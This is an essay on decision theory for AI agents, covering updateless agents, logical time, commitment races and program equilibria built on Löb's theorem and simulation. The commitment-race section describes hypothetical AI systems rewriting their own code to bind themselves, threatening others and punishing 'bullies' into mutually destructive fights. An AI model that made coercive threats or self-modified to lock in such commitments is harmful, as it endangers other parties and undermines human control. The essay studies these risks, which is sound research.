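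In some problems, the agent may know the critical fact from the start. Imagine someone who builds an agent to plant flowers, and who runs it only if they can predict from its code that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. The problem is like ASP, with the agent's existence in place of the money in the box. An agent that chose its policy before working out whether it exists would choose to plant. But if its starting axioms describe the agent itself, it may be able to infer its existence immediately, and then no value of *f* makes the choice early enough.

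Proof-searching agents may have no suitable moment to choose a policy. *Predictable exploration* considers an agent that stops searching and takes one box immediately, so that Omega can still find a proof of the agent's choice. The post argues that such an agent probably couldn't reason this way successfully at any length of proof search, because of the limits on what a system can prove about its own proofs. According to the post, a logical inductor quite likely does have a suitable moment. A related proposal, *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, also depends on an early time that somebody has to give the agent, though its author would have preferred the agent to find this time itself.

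Readers of Demski's post proposed several ways around the difficulty. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for bets and predictors of this kind at the very start and immediately decide how to handle any it found. Demski replied that the agent's beliefs would not yet be good enough for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier state to decide how the early state should choose the policy. Soto answered that this adds protection against learning too much, but lets an even more ignorant reasoner influence the result. He thinks the two dangers are updating too little and updating too much, so no general method can avoid both unless the agent already knows which information it wants to use.

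Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that updates too little might hand control to beings we do not think exist, while one that updates too much might miss chances to cooperate. This standard gives a designer something to aim for, but people's intuitions differ sharply over cases such as the bet on pi.

Demski also identifies a problem that he thinks no choice of *f* can fix. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. If it crosses during one of the agent's random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually convince itself that crossing means disaster. It will then cross only in the random trials, which confirm its belief. A slower *f* delays this but does not prevent it. Demski had not checked the proof in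 detail, and Christiano doubted it.

### Whether an agent could learn to take one box

An agent that met the predictor many times might not need an early stopping point, because it could learn from the results that one-boxing earns more. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, and Demski argued about this in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to study decisions separately from learning, since a real agent would have to learn that the predictor is accurate. She points out that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, any standard learning algorithm will end up one-boxing because that choice earns more money.

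Demski asked what would happen in repeated ASP. Kosoy answered that it depends on the predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that taking one box for long enough gets the box filled, and will settle on taking one box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's code, the agent will settle on taking two. She was not convinced that this second version is a fair problem. She had once joked about a "predictor" consisting of a single line of code that always defects, with a comment saying that it defects only because it knows you will.

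Demski raised the case of an agent that cares little about the future. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box then costs the agent $1,000 now and brings it $1,000,000 at the next meeting, which is worth it unless the agent values a dollar at the next meeting at less than a tenth of a cent now. Meetings would have to be extremely far apart for that. But the last meeting in any series has no later meeting to affect, so what the agent has learned from experience no longer gives it a reason to take one box there. If the agent can tell which meeting is the last, its reason for taking one box in the meeting before may disappear as well, and so on back through the series.

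Kosoy replied that an agent with such preferences should take both boxes, because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski argued that if the agent and the predictor both think for a while before they first meet, and the predictor gets even the first round right, a one-boxer earns more in that round, so no amount of impatience justifies two-boxing. Kosoy objected that an agent with so much more computing power than the predictor could always compute the prediction and do the opposite, so one can't assume that the predictor is right. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no motive to.

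They came closer together when Demski stopped treating the decision as a single event at the end of the agent's thinking. He proposed an agent that spends the first part of its time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, trying only to do as well as possible in each. It could notice that deciding early gives a better result in some of them, and then decide early in the real problem. He conceded that it might notice this too late, in which case two-boxing would probably be the best it could do.

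Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and described how her own approach could achieve it. Her agents learn hypotheses that may describe only part of their surroundings, and they choose actions based on the payoff each hypothesis guarantees. In her model, the agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that simulates it at the start of each round. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to simulate. Otherwise, the predictor may assume the agent will defect. The agent can learn that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and avoids programs the predictor can't simulate. This hypothesis guarantees the agent the payoff from mutual cooperation, so the agent settles on cooperating.

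This is a good answer when the agent has many rounds to learn in and the predictor can see how much computation the agent uses. The agent also has to give up lengthy computation during the round, whereas policy selection lets it think for as long as it likes after choosing a policy. Neither Kosoy's model nor Demski's practising agent shows how an agent would do well in a single encounter unlike any it had met or imagined before.

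### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, an earlier attempt to build an agent on a logical inductor, also takes one box in repeated ASP. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, by the LessWrong contributor Diffractor, explains why the standard inductor-based agent does not. That agent learns what each action pays by occasionally trying it at random. The weak predictor cannot foresee these trials, so the amount in the box does not depend on which action the agent tries. Two-boxing therefore always seems to pay $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes and ends up with $1,000 a round.

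The asymptotic agent has a finite list of models of its situation. Each model is a function that takes a strategy and returns the payoff it would earn. The agent first discards the models that return the wrong payoff when the agent itself is the input. It then picks the remaining model in which a well-chosen strategy earns the most, and follows that strategy. If the actual payoff is lower than the model predicted, the agent is more likely to discard that model at the next check.

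The correct model of ASP uses the agent's strategy to determine both the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast. "Always take one box" therefore earns $1,000,000 in the model, even though the agent could compute the actual prediction. An agent that learns to rely on this model takes one box every time and needs no random trials to reach that policy.

The list of models has to be finite because the agent is so optimistic. With an infinite list, it could keep pressing a button forever even if every press gave a shock. If the list has models in which the button gives one shock, two shocks, three shocks and so on before rewarding every later press, then some model always predicts that the next press will bring a reward, however many shocks the agent has had. The theory also treats each decision separately, and the agent does not pay in counterfactual mugging. Diffractor found that a theorem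 in the original paper about how well the agent performs was false, and could neither prove nor disprove a replacement.

Demski thought that policy selection fulfilled the hopes behind this theory without "getting game theory horribly wrong". Part of his complaint was that asymptotic agents seemed to crash into each other in chicken, but Diffractor later disputed this argument in a write-up. Policy selection also doesn't need a list of ready-made models. In the early stage of policy selection, an agent still treats the prediction as depending on its policy, because it has not yet computed the prediction.

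## Two players who each want to decide first

Policy selection helps an agent when its early choice influences what a partner or predictor does. If both players choose their policies early, each is trying to get the other to respond to its choice. We need to clarify what "early" means to work out what happens then, because two programs that reason about each other may not share a clock.

### Logical time

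Demski uses the term logical time for the order in which choices and computed facts depend on one another. Suppose a chess player imagines the game that would likely follow if she moved her bishop, sees herself lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game comes before her actual move in logical time because the move depends on how that game ended. Demski meant the idea as an aid to intuition and did not want anyone to formalize it, except as part of a theory of how logical facts depend on one another.

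Logical order can be the reverse of order in time. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in decision theory, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert without money. The driver will take him to town only if he expects the man to pay on arrival. In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist expert at reading faces. The driver chooses hours before the hitchhiker does, but he takes the hitchhiker's choice into account, so the hitchhiker's choice is logically earlier.

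The driver cannot simulate the hitchhiker's mind, but he has learned from other people how expressions relate to behaviour. Demski places that general connection earlier in logical time than either man's choice. The hitchhiker could still spoil the prediction by reconsidering during the ride, so to get a lift he has to show that his decision is final.

Demski also argues that, in logical time, every game is a repeated game. An agent can forecast a game by looking at smaller versions of it, including the same game between the same players after less thinking, and can treat these as earlier rounds. Two players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

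This makes cooperation possible but far from certain. According to the folk theorem, repeated games have a vast number of equilibria, many of them bad for everyone. Demski remarks in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose two players meet ten times, with the usual payoffs. Each can either always defect or cooperate until the other defects. Two conditional cooperators get 20 each, and two defectors get 10 each. If a defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 9. Each strategy is the best response to itself, so the players have to find the better equilibrium, as the hunters do.

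### Which player is earlier

There are at least four ways to decide which of two players is logically earlier. We could pick the player that computes less, the player that the other simulates, the player whose axioms the other can prove sound, or the player whose choice determines the other's. These tests often give the same answer, but the two proofs about Newcomb's problem show that they can conflict.

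In both proofs, one side reasons in PA without a time limit and the other reasons in ZFC with one. The ZFC side computes less, and the PA side can trace its whole run, so the ZFC side counts as earlier by the first two tests. But ZFC proves that PA is sound, so the PA side counts as earlier by the third test.

Demski describes this as logical time with two dimensions, one for the length of proofs and one for the strength of axioms. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent is later in length and the predictor is later in strength. The agent can recognise only that it is later in length. It sees that the prediction has a short proof and concludes that it cannot influence it. From outside, we can see that agents do better if they act as if they control the prediction.

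The fourth test explains why. The prediction depends on the agent's program, since a program that always takes one box would find the million, but the agent takes both boxes whatever the prediction is. The agent is therefore earlier by this test, even though it computes more and simulates the predictor.

| Test for the earlier player | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor | Ten-dollar game |
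|---|---|---|---|
| **Computes less** | Agent | Predictor | Human |
| **The other simulates it** | Agent | Predictor | Human |
| **The other can vouch for its axioms** | Predictor | Agent | UDT agent, loosely |
| **Its choice determines the other's** | Agent | Agent | Human |

The third test fits the ten-dollar game only loosely, because a person doesn't reason from a fixed set of axioms. But the human who writes 9 relies on the UDT agent's calculations being correct. The UDT agent doesn't need to assume the same about him, because it runs his reasoning and gets the number from that.

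In the last entry in the table, the human writes 9 only because the UDT agent's rule is to give its best response. The UDT agent's rule therefore comes first, then the human's number, then the UDT agent's number. It makes more sense to order the choices than the players, because one player's policy can come before the other player's choice and its action after it.

The fourth test is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "logically earlier", which is that others can take a choice into account when making theirs. The other three tests look for signs of this. For example, a short computation is easier to take into account than a long one, but a predictor with the right axioms can take a long one into account too. The fourth test also shows the agent's mistake in ASP, which is to choose as if the prediction came first when its own choice is the earlier one.

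With logical inductors, the two dimensions merge into one, because an inductor gradually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove, and more computing time therefore has much the same effect as stronger axioms. Circular prediction is still possible, since an inductor that has run only briefly can forecast a far more powerful agent if that agent has settled into a regular pattern. The forecast can be wrong, because the more powerful agent always adds a little information that the forecast did not include.

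### Two updateless agents

Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT has an advantage over agents that respond to what they learn, but no good way to deal with other UDT agents. In chicken, a UDT agent can commit to driving straight, or to never giving way to anyone who has made such a commitment. An opponent that learns of either commitment and plays its best response has to accept it.

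If both players follow UDT, neither waits to respond to the other. Demski compares them to two people who write their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's. This is a poor way to coordinate, but choosing before looking is the central idea of UDT.

Demski first says that a UDT agent would like to move first in every game, then corrects this to wanting the option of moving first. An agent with that option can still decide to wait, so the option seems to have no downside. But when two agents both have it, they enter what he calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each tries to work out how the other's policy depends on its own, and has to do so before it learns anything that would make the other's policy look fixed.

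Choosing policies instead of actions also gives the two agents more options. In a game with two actions, there are four possible rules for responding to the other player's action. There are 16 rules for responding to the other player's choice among those four, and 65,536 for responding to a choice among those 16. Yet an agent that wants others to take its policy into account must choose quickly and in a simple, predictable way. Two agents that choose policies early therefore face the same coordination problem as two agents that choose actions late, but with more options and less time to think.

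An updateless agent can coordinate with copies of itself because they share a prior, but separate agents may have different priors. Demski sees the same difficulty in moral theories that ask people to choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position in society they will have. Everyone would have to be behind the same veil, and nobody can check this from behind their own. People often have similar expectations because they have lived in the same world, but an agent that goes back to the beliefs it had before it learned anything can't rely on that shared experience.

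Demski concludes that players need to learn about each other to reach a good equilibrium, and that they may therefore have to update on what they compute. He still thinks it is wise to be updateless about ordinary observations, but he is uncomfortable treating computations and observations so differently.

Slepnev was less troubled and replied that multiplayer games have no best player. If a game has several equilibria, the best strategy depends on which one the other player is aiming for. Demski accepted this but thought a theory should do more. Decision theory can at least identify the best choice for an agent acting alone, given its uncertainty about its surroundings, and he wanted a theory of games that could do the same for uncertainty about other players.

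### Punishing a player who chose to be reckless

A commenter on the same post thought that a UDT agent could deter some early commitments. In chicken, UDT swerves for a madman who will drive straight whatever happens. A clever opponent who knows this might turn himself into a madman. The commenter considered this a different case, because the agent's response affects whether the opponent becomes a madman as well as whether they crash. If the agent would crash into anyone who had become reckless for this reason, a clever opponent would foresee the crash and stay sane.

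Dai replied that this needs logical updatelessness, since the agent would have to drive straight even after proving that its opponent will too. The commenter then proposed a formula for an agent that chooses by proof. For each action, the agent finds the highest lower bound it can prove on its payoff, then takes the action with the highest bound.

If the outcomes of chicken are ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), swerving guarantees at least 2. Driving straight guarantees 4 if the agent can prove that its opponent will swerve, and otherwise only 1. The agent therefore swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Two such agents both swerve and get 3 each, because neither can prove what the other will do.

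The agent drives straight against an opponent that swerves whenever the agent drives straight. But it swerves against the madman, and also against an opponent that first checks whether the agent swerves against madmen and, if it does, drives straight. The commenter had hoped to deter this last kind of opponent.

Dai asked the commenter to imagine a human playing against this agent, which has enough computing power to simulate the human. Dai said that in the human's place he would not swerve, because the agent would find this out and swerve instead. The commenter agreed that the human wins, but pointed out that the human has to assume PA is consistent. Otherwise, the human would have to worry that the agent might falsely prove that he will swerve, and drive straight into him.

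This is a fair account of what the human needs to know, but it doesn't make the original proposal work. To deter reckless opponents, the proof-based agent would have to keep driving straight after proving that a crash is coming. It would also have to distinguish a driver who became reckless because of its policy from one who would have been reckless anyway, and it does neither.

### Commitment races

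Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how such contests could end in disaster. He considers agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, even one made to exploit it.

In a game like chicken, a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so the one who commits first can control the one who commits later. "First" here means before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have done. They may then commit too early, while they know little, and later find that their commitments conflict.

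Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One uses Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

These can clash when, for example, A and B divide $10 and B has no use for more than $5. Nash's solution gives them $5 each. Kalai–Smorodinsky divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, which is $10 for A and $5 for B, so A gets $6.67 and B gets $3.33. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to $11.67. Each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments require both to fight.

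The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar trap in 1984. Two people share an island, and one has become known for carrying out every threat. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The other escapes by becoming someone who ignores every threat. The bomb's owner later forgets this and makes his usual threat over a coconut. The other ignores it, so he sets off the bomb and kills them both.

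Kokotajlo did not claim that disaster was the default outcome, and he was not certain that the problem was a big one. Humans seldom ruin each other this way, but he thought AI systems might find it easier to bind themselves, by changing their own code, and to prove they had done so. Such systems might not behave like his consequentialists, though. A bully gains nothing by threatening an agent that never gives in, but that agent may suffer if it meets someone who has already committed to carrying out a threat.

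### Refusing unfair demands

Yudkowsky argued in reply that only foolish agents would get into such races. If he considers $5 out of $10 fair and someone demands $6, he will accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing early doesn't help, because he applies the same rule to any demand, no matter when the other player made it.

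| Demand | Chance of acceptance, just under | Average for the player demanding, just under | Average for the player responding, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$6** | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| **$8** | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| **$9** | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

In the ten-dollar game, a UDT agent that followed this rule would write 1 in reply to a 9 only slightly more than half the time, and a human who understood this would write 5. Against a human who writes 9 regardless, the agent would earn about 44 cents less on average than if it always wrote 1, whereas always writing 5 would earn it a full dollar less.

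The rule works less well if the players disagree about what is fair. If A sincerely thinks it deserves $6 and B accepts with a probability just under 5/6, A averages almost $5 and B almost $3.33. Both would do better if B just accepted. The loss is much smaller than in the all-out war in Kokotajlo's example, but it grows with the disagreement. Another commenter pointed out that a player might punish others for having different ideas of fairness, to change those ideas. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such contests, but the commenter saw no reason to expect that of most of them.

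Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and was not sure that a good solution existed. He did not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's rule into a decision theory. He thought it plausible that agents could do no better than compete as cleverly as possible to make good commitments quickly, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he could not resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

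### Refusing to look

A commitment influences another player only if that player learns of it. In chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold so that he won't see his opponent throw out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. A program can do the same by refusing to simulate its opponent. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is itself a kind of commitment, because the blindfolded driver has decided to act on his existing beliefs and may hope that the other driver will see this and adapt. If each driver expects the other to be watching, they can still crash.

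*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) tries to build a general solution on refusing to look at what the other player will do. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The post argues that an agent need not hurry, because it only has to commit before it simulates the other player and before it has computed so much that the other player can no longer simulate it. Until then, it can think as carefully as it likes about what to demand.

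Two agents that commit without looking may still demand more than the whole pie between them, so in the post's scheme each punishes the other by an amount that grows with the excess. Suppose each claims 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so exceeding the pie by 2 points destroys 6 per cent of it. If both claim 55 per cent, each gets 35, and if both claim 60, each gets 20. The additional half-point penalty discourages a player from claiming 70 per cent on the chance of meeting someone who asks for only 30.

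The post's author had two doubts within days. An agent might imagine the other player accurately enough to be influenced while it was still deciding what to demand. More seriously, an agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to any player that had irrevocably committed without knowing of the exception. The exception helps the agent against such players and gives nobody a reason to become one. But if agents adopt it, a player that commits without knowing of it gets what it demands, so committing early becomes advantageous again. The author now claims only that the graduated punishment may stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

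A commenter had argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes whoever decided to become the rock. If many rocks were once clever players who hid their origins, others would learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them. This answer is reasonable where players expect such suspicion, but it doesn't help against a player too simple to foresee the refusal. The post's author thought, however, that even a simple mind might imagine some of the simpler rules a complex one uses.

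Other proposals accept that players may make conflicting commitments and try to reduce the harm. One requires a delay before a commitment becomes binding, so that each player can then confirm or withdraw it depending on what the others have decided. Another is a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement about how to settle conflicts that leaves no player worse off than it would have been without the agreement. For example, two players who would have fought over a prize might instead draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have had in the fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on such agreements in April 2026. These agreements don't determine who should get the larger share, but they reduce the harm when the players get this wrong.

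### The stag hunt without a leader

A commitment race makes sense only if the leader gets more than the follower, as in chicken and the ten-dollar game. In the stag hunt the players' interests agree, so neither cares which of them commits to hunting stag first.

Following is safer because a player that matches its partner never hunts stag alone. Two cautious players might therefore both decide to follow. If each program runs the other and copies its choice, A's program starts B's, which starts A's again, and neither ever chooses. If both give up after a time limit and hunt hare, each gets 3, although either would have hunted stag if the other had chosen to.

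The table shows the payoffs, assuming that two players who both wait to match end up hunting hare in this way. Each cell lists the player's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner commits to stag | Partner waits to match | Partner commits to hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player commits to stag** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player waits to match** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Player commits to hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

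Committing to stag is better than waiting when waiting partners are more than three times as common as partners committed to hare, the same threshold as in the stronger agent's choice between committing and matching. Suppose 5 per cent of partners are committed to hare. A player then does better by committing to stag if more than 15 per cent wait, and by waiting if fewer do. At exactly 15 per cent, both policies give an average payoff of 3.8.

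When most players have committed to stag, each one can safely let its partner go first and guard against the occasional hare hunter. If too many players do this, they start meeting each other and hunting hare. This is almost the opposite of a commitment race, since each player would rather its partner took the risk of going first.

Demski's other concern, that early choices are uninformed, still applies. An agent that commits to an action before it knows anything about its partner might think the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and so commit to hare. If its partner does the same, both get 3, and neither will change its mind after learning that the other could easily have been persuaded to hunt stag. An agent that leaves its decision open avoids this mistake but may wait for a partner that is also waiting.

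Unequal computing power can help the players settle who should lead. If both know which of them is weaker, they can follow a convention that the weaker one hunts stag and the stronger one works this out and does the same. The stronger agent gets 4 in the stag hunt whether it leads or follows, but in chicken it would have reason to reject such a convention, because it would always have to swerve. A convention that the stronger agent leads would be harder to follow, since the weaker one may be unable to work out what the stronger one will do. In the discussion of chicken, Dai pointed out that an agent that thinks more can lose a chance to cooperate because it becomes too hard to predict.

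Evenly matched players have no such sign of who should lead. This is a problem in chicken, where the drivers crash if both commit to going straight, but not in a stag hunt, where hunters who both commit to stag get 4 each.

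## Two players who read each other's programs with unequal resources

If two programs, A and B, each simulate the other and copy its choice, neither ever halts, whether they are playing the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma. No amount of computing power lets A finish simulating B if B's program starts by running A.

The oldest way around this regress is to compare code. A program can cooperate if its partner's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defect. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit this program, both get 2, and a player who switched to any other program would get at most 1. This makes the pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), two such programs defect against each other if their code differs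 in any detail. A stronger agent and a weaker one will almost certainly have different code, so they need a method that depends on what the partner's program does.

### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which searches for a proof in PA that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if not. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so we might expect both searches to fail. In fact both succeed, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

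If PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" only if it can also prove P. For example, PA cannot prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" unless it is inconsistent, even though it seems harmless to assume that whatever PA proves is true.

Let P be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If PA proves P, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. PA can prove this implication from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

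The two programs don't need the same code or even the same axioms to cooperate, although unequal axioms mattered a great deal in the two proofs about Newcomb's problem. One FairBot could assume that PA is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate, because both can use the part of the argument that needs only PA.

The outcome depends on what the programs search for. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that the argument works the same way whatever the two actions are. If two hunters each hunt hare when they find a proof that the other will, and otherwise hunt stag, both will hunt hare. A designer therefore has to make the program search for a proof of the outcome the designer wants.

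### Unequal proof limits

FairBot's proof search has no limit, so no real computer could run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only consider proofs of at most *k* characters. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about such programs. Suppose we can prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. The theorem then gives a proof of *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

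Two FairBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

Critch's theorem also covers players with different proof-search limits. Once both limits are above a threshold that depends on the two programs, both players cooperate, even if one can search a million times further than the other. The theorem guarantees that this threshold exists but does not give its value. The longer search neither helps nor hurts the stronger player. If the weaker player's limit is too short for it to find a proof that its partner cooperates, it defects. The stronger player then finds no such proof either, assuming its axioms are sound, so it also defects.

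In the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. To find this second proof, PrudentBot generally has to assume that PA is consistent. The second proof is unnecessary in the stag hunt, since the best response to a partner who always hunts stag is to hunt stag.

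### A weaker hunter that proves what a stronger one will do

In the stag hunt, a weak partner hunted hare because it forecast A's behaviour crudely and did not realise that A would match its choice. A partner that can read A's program and search for proofs does better. The argument below adapts Oesterheld's (2022) proof in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* for a prisoner's dilemma between a program that searches for proofs and one that simulates it. The stag hunt version is not a published result.

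B, the weaker agent, checks every proof of up to *k* characters. It hunts stag if one of them proves that A hunts stag, and otherwise hunts hare. A, the stronger agent, runs B's program to the end and hunts whatever B hunts.

1. If there is a proof of at most *k* characters that A hunts stag, B finds it and hunts stag. This follows from B's program.
2. If B hunts stag, A hunts stag. This follows from A's program.
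3. So if there is a proof of at most *k* characters that A hunts stag, then A hunts stag.

Step 3 has the form that the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires, so for every *k* above some threshold, there is a proof that A hunts stag. The length of this proof grows only with the number of digits in *k*, so it fits within a large enough limit. B finds the proof and hunts stag, A does the same, and both get 4.

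B cannot run A's program, because A's run contains a complete run of B and so always takes longer than B's own. The proof uses only the fact that A copies B's simulated move, which B can read from A's code.

B could also follow the simpler rule of hunting stag if it proves that "if I hunt stag, A hunts stag". This conditional is step 2, so B doesn't need Löb's theorem. Sound axioms also rule out spurious proofs of it, like those in the models of Newcomb's problem. If B proved that it was going to hunt hare, it would also have a proof of the conditional and would hunt stag, so it would have proved something false.

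The simpler rule is also more practical because A has to finish running B. If proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, so even a very powerful A could not run a B that tried them all. A could much more easily run a B that only checks how A's program ends.

Without A's description, B cannot establish step 2. Its search ends without a proof, so it hunts hare. A computes this and hunts hare too, and both get 3. A false description would be worse for B, because B might find a valid proof about the wrong program and hunt stag alone. Even the correct code may not be enough. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. But B does not have to understand everything A computes if A's program ends with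 a plain rule to copy B and nothing A computes earlier can override that rule.

The argument also depends on the game. In the stag hunt, copying B is A's best response, so A needs no commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, an A that simulates B and plays the best response will defect, so B finds no proof that A cooperates, and B defects too. In chicken, if B looks for a proof that A swerves when B drives straight, B will find one and drive straight, and A will have to swerve. Reading A's program then gives B the same advantage that the human has in the ten-dollar game.

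### Simulation that stops at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, keeps simulation but ensures that it ends. His program immediately cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its partner's program, with its own code as input, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation usually starts another, but every program in the chain has a probability ε of ending it by cooperating. The earlier programs copy that result, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat.

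In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a player who always defects against this program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. For this to be less than the 2 from cooperating, ε has to be below one half.

In the stag hunt, the program would hunt stag with probability ε and otherwise copy its partner. Two such programs always get 4 each. A smaller ε makes the program safer against a partner who always hunts hare, but also makes it take longer to run. In the table, two such programs use the same ε when paired with each other.

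| Chance of stopping (ε) | Average number of nested simulations | Chance of at least 20 | Payoff if the partner always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 99 | 82 per cent | 2.97 |
| **0.05** | 19 | 36 per cent | 2.85 |
| **0.1** | 9 | 12 per cent | 2.70 |
| **0.2** | 4 | 1 per cent | 2.40 |

A hunter with little computing power has to choose a large ε and accept more risk, but only one of the two hunters has to stop at random. Oesterheld notes that in the prisoner's dilemma two such programs cooperate as long as at least one has an ε above zero. In the stag hunt, A could therefore copy B every time and never hunt stag alone, leaving B with all of the risk.

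Random stopping ends the regress but doesn't make A's program easier to run. If A computes for a long time before it starts simulating B, B cannot finish even one simulation of A. A would have to submit a faster program, or B would have to search for a proof instead of simulating. Oesterheld shows that in the prisoner's dilemma, a proof-searching program cooperates with one that simulates and stops at random. The players don't have to agree on a method beforehand, so each can use the one that suits its resources.

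In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggested that a program could also avoid some of the computation by recognising that its partner works in the same way, and then drawing the number of levels at random instead of running each simulation. He also pointed out that a player can run its partner thousands of times only if the partner doesn't simulate it back, because otherwise every run would start thousands more.

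A program that simulated two partners would start 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so the number of simulations would tend to grow whenever ε is below one half. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the simulations the same list of random numbers, with one more number removed at each level down. The simulations then all stop at the same level, and a program can look back over several earlier levels instead of just one. If the real players also share the list, they can reach any combination of payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Without a shared list, they cannot reach some of these combinations.

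### A simulation that both players watch

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) replace the players' separate simulations with one shared simulation. A device runs both agents' programs against each other and shows both players the result before they choose.

Simulating a partner does not help in the prisoner's dilemma if the simulated agents cannot run simulations themselves. An agent that has watched a simulation then knows that it is in the real game, where its choice can no longer affect what its partner sees, so it defects. The simulated agents therefore have to be able to watch a simulation too, as do the agents inside that one, and so on. To prevent an endless chain, each attempt to start a simulation has a chance of failing, say 1 per cent. No agent can then tell whether it is real or simulated.

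Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and then always defect. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, an agent that defects has a 1 per cent chance of being in the real game, where it gets 3. Otherwise its partner sees the defection one level up, and both players get 1. Defecting therefore yields 1.02 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating.

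A device like this would also let B see how A behaves without running A's program. But the device would have to run A about 99 times on average before the real game, so it would need far more computing power than A. B would also have to trust whoever operated it.

Because of this equivalence, joint simulation has all the equilibria of repeated games, including bad ones. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of an agent that insists on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, and punishes any refusal. In the stag hunt, both players could hunt hare at every level. They could also hunt stag after an odd number of simulations and hare after an even number, for an average payoff of about 3.5 each, and neither could gain by being the only one to depart from this pattern. The hunters therefore still have to choose an equilibrium.

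### Seeing only how alike the players are

Oesterheld told Filan that he had mixed feelings about results of this kind, because so many of the possible equilibria are bad. He suggested that players who know less about each other might have fewer equilibria to choose from. In similarity-based cooperation, which he and four colleagues proposed in 2023, the players see only a number that measures how different their programs are, not each other's code.

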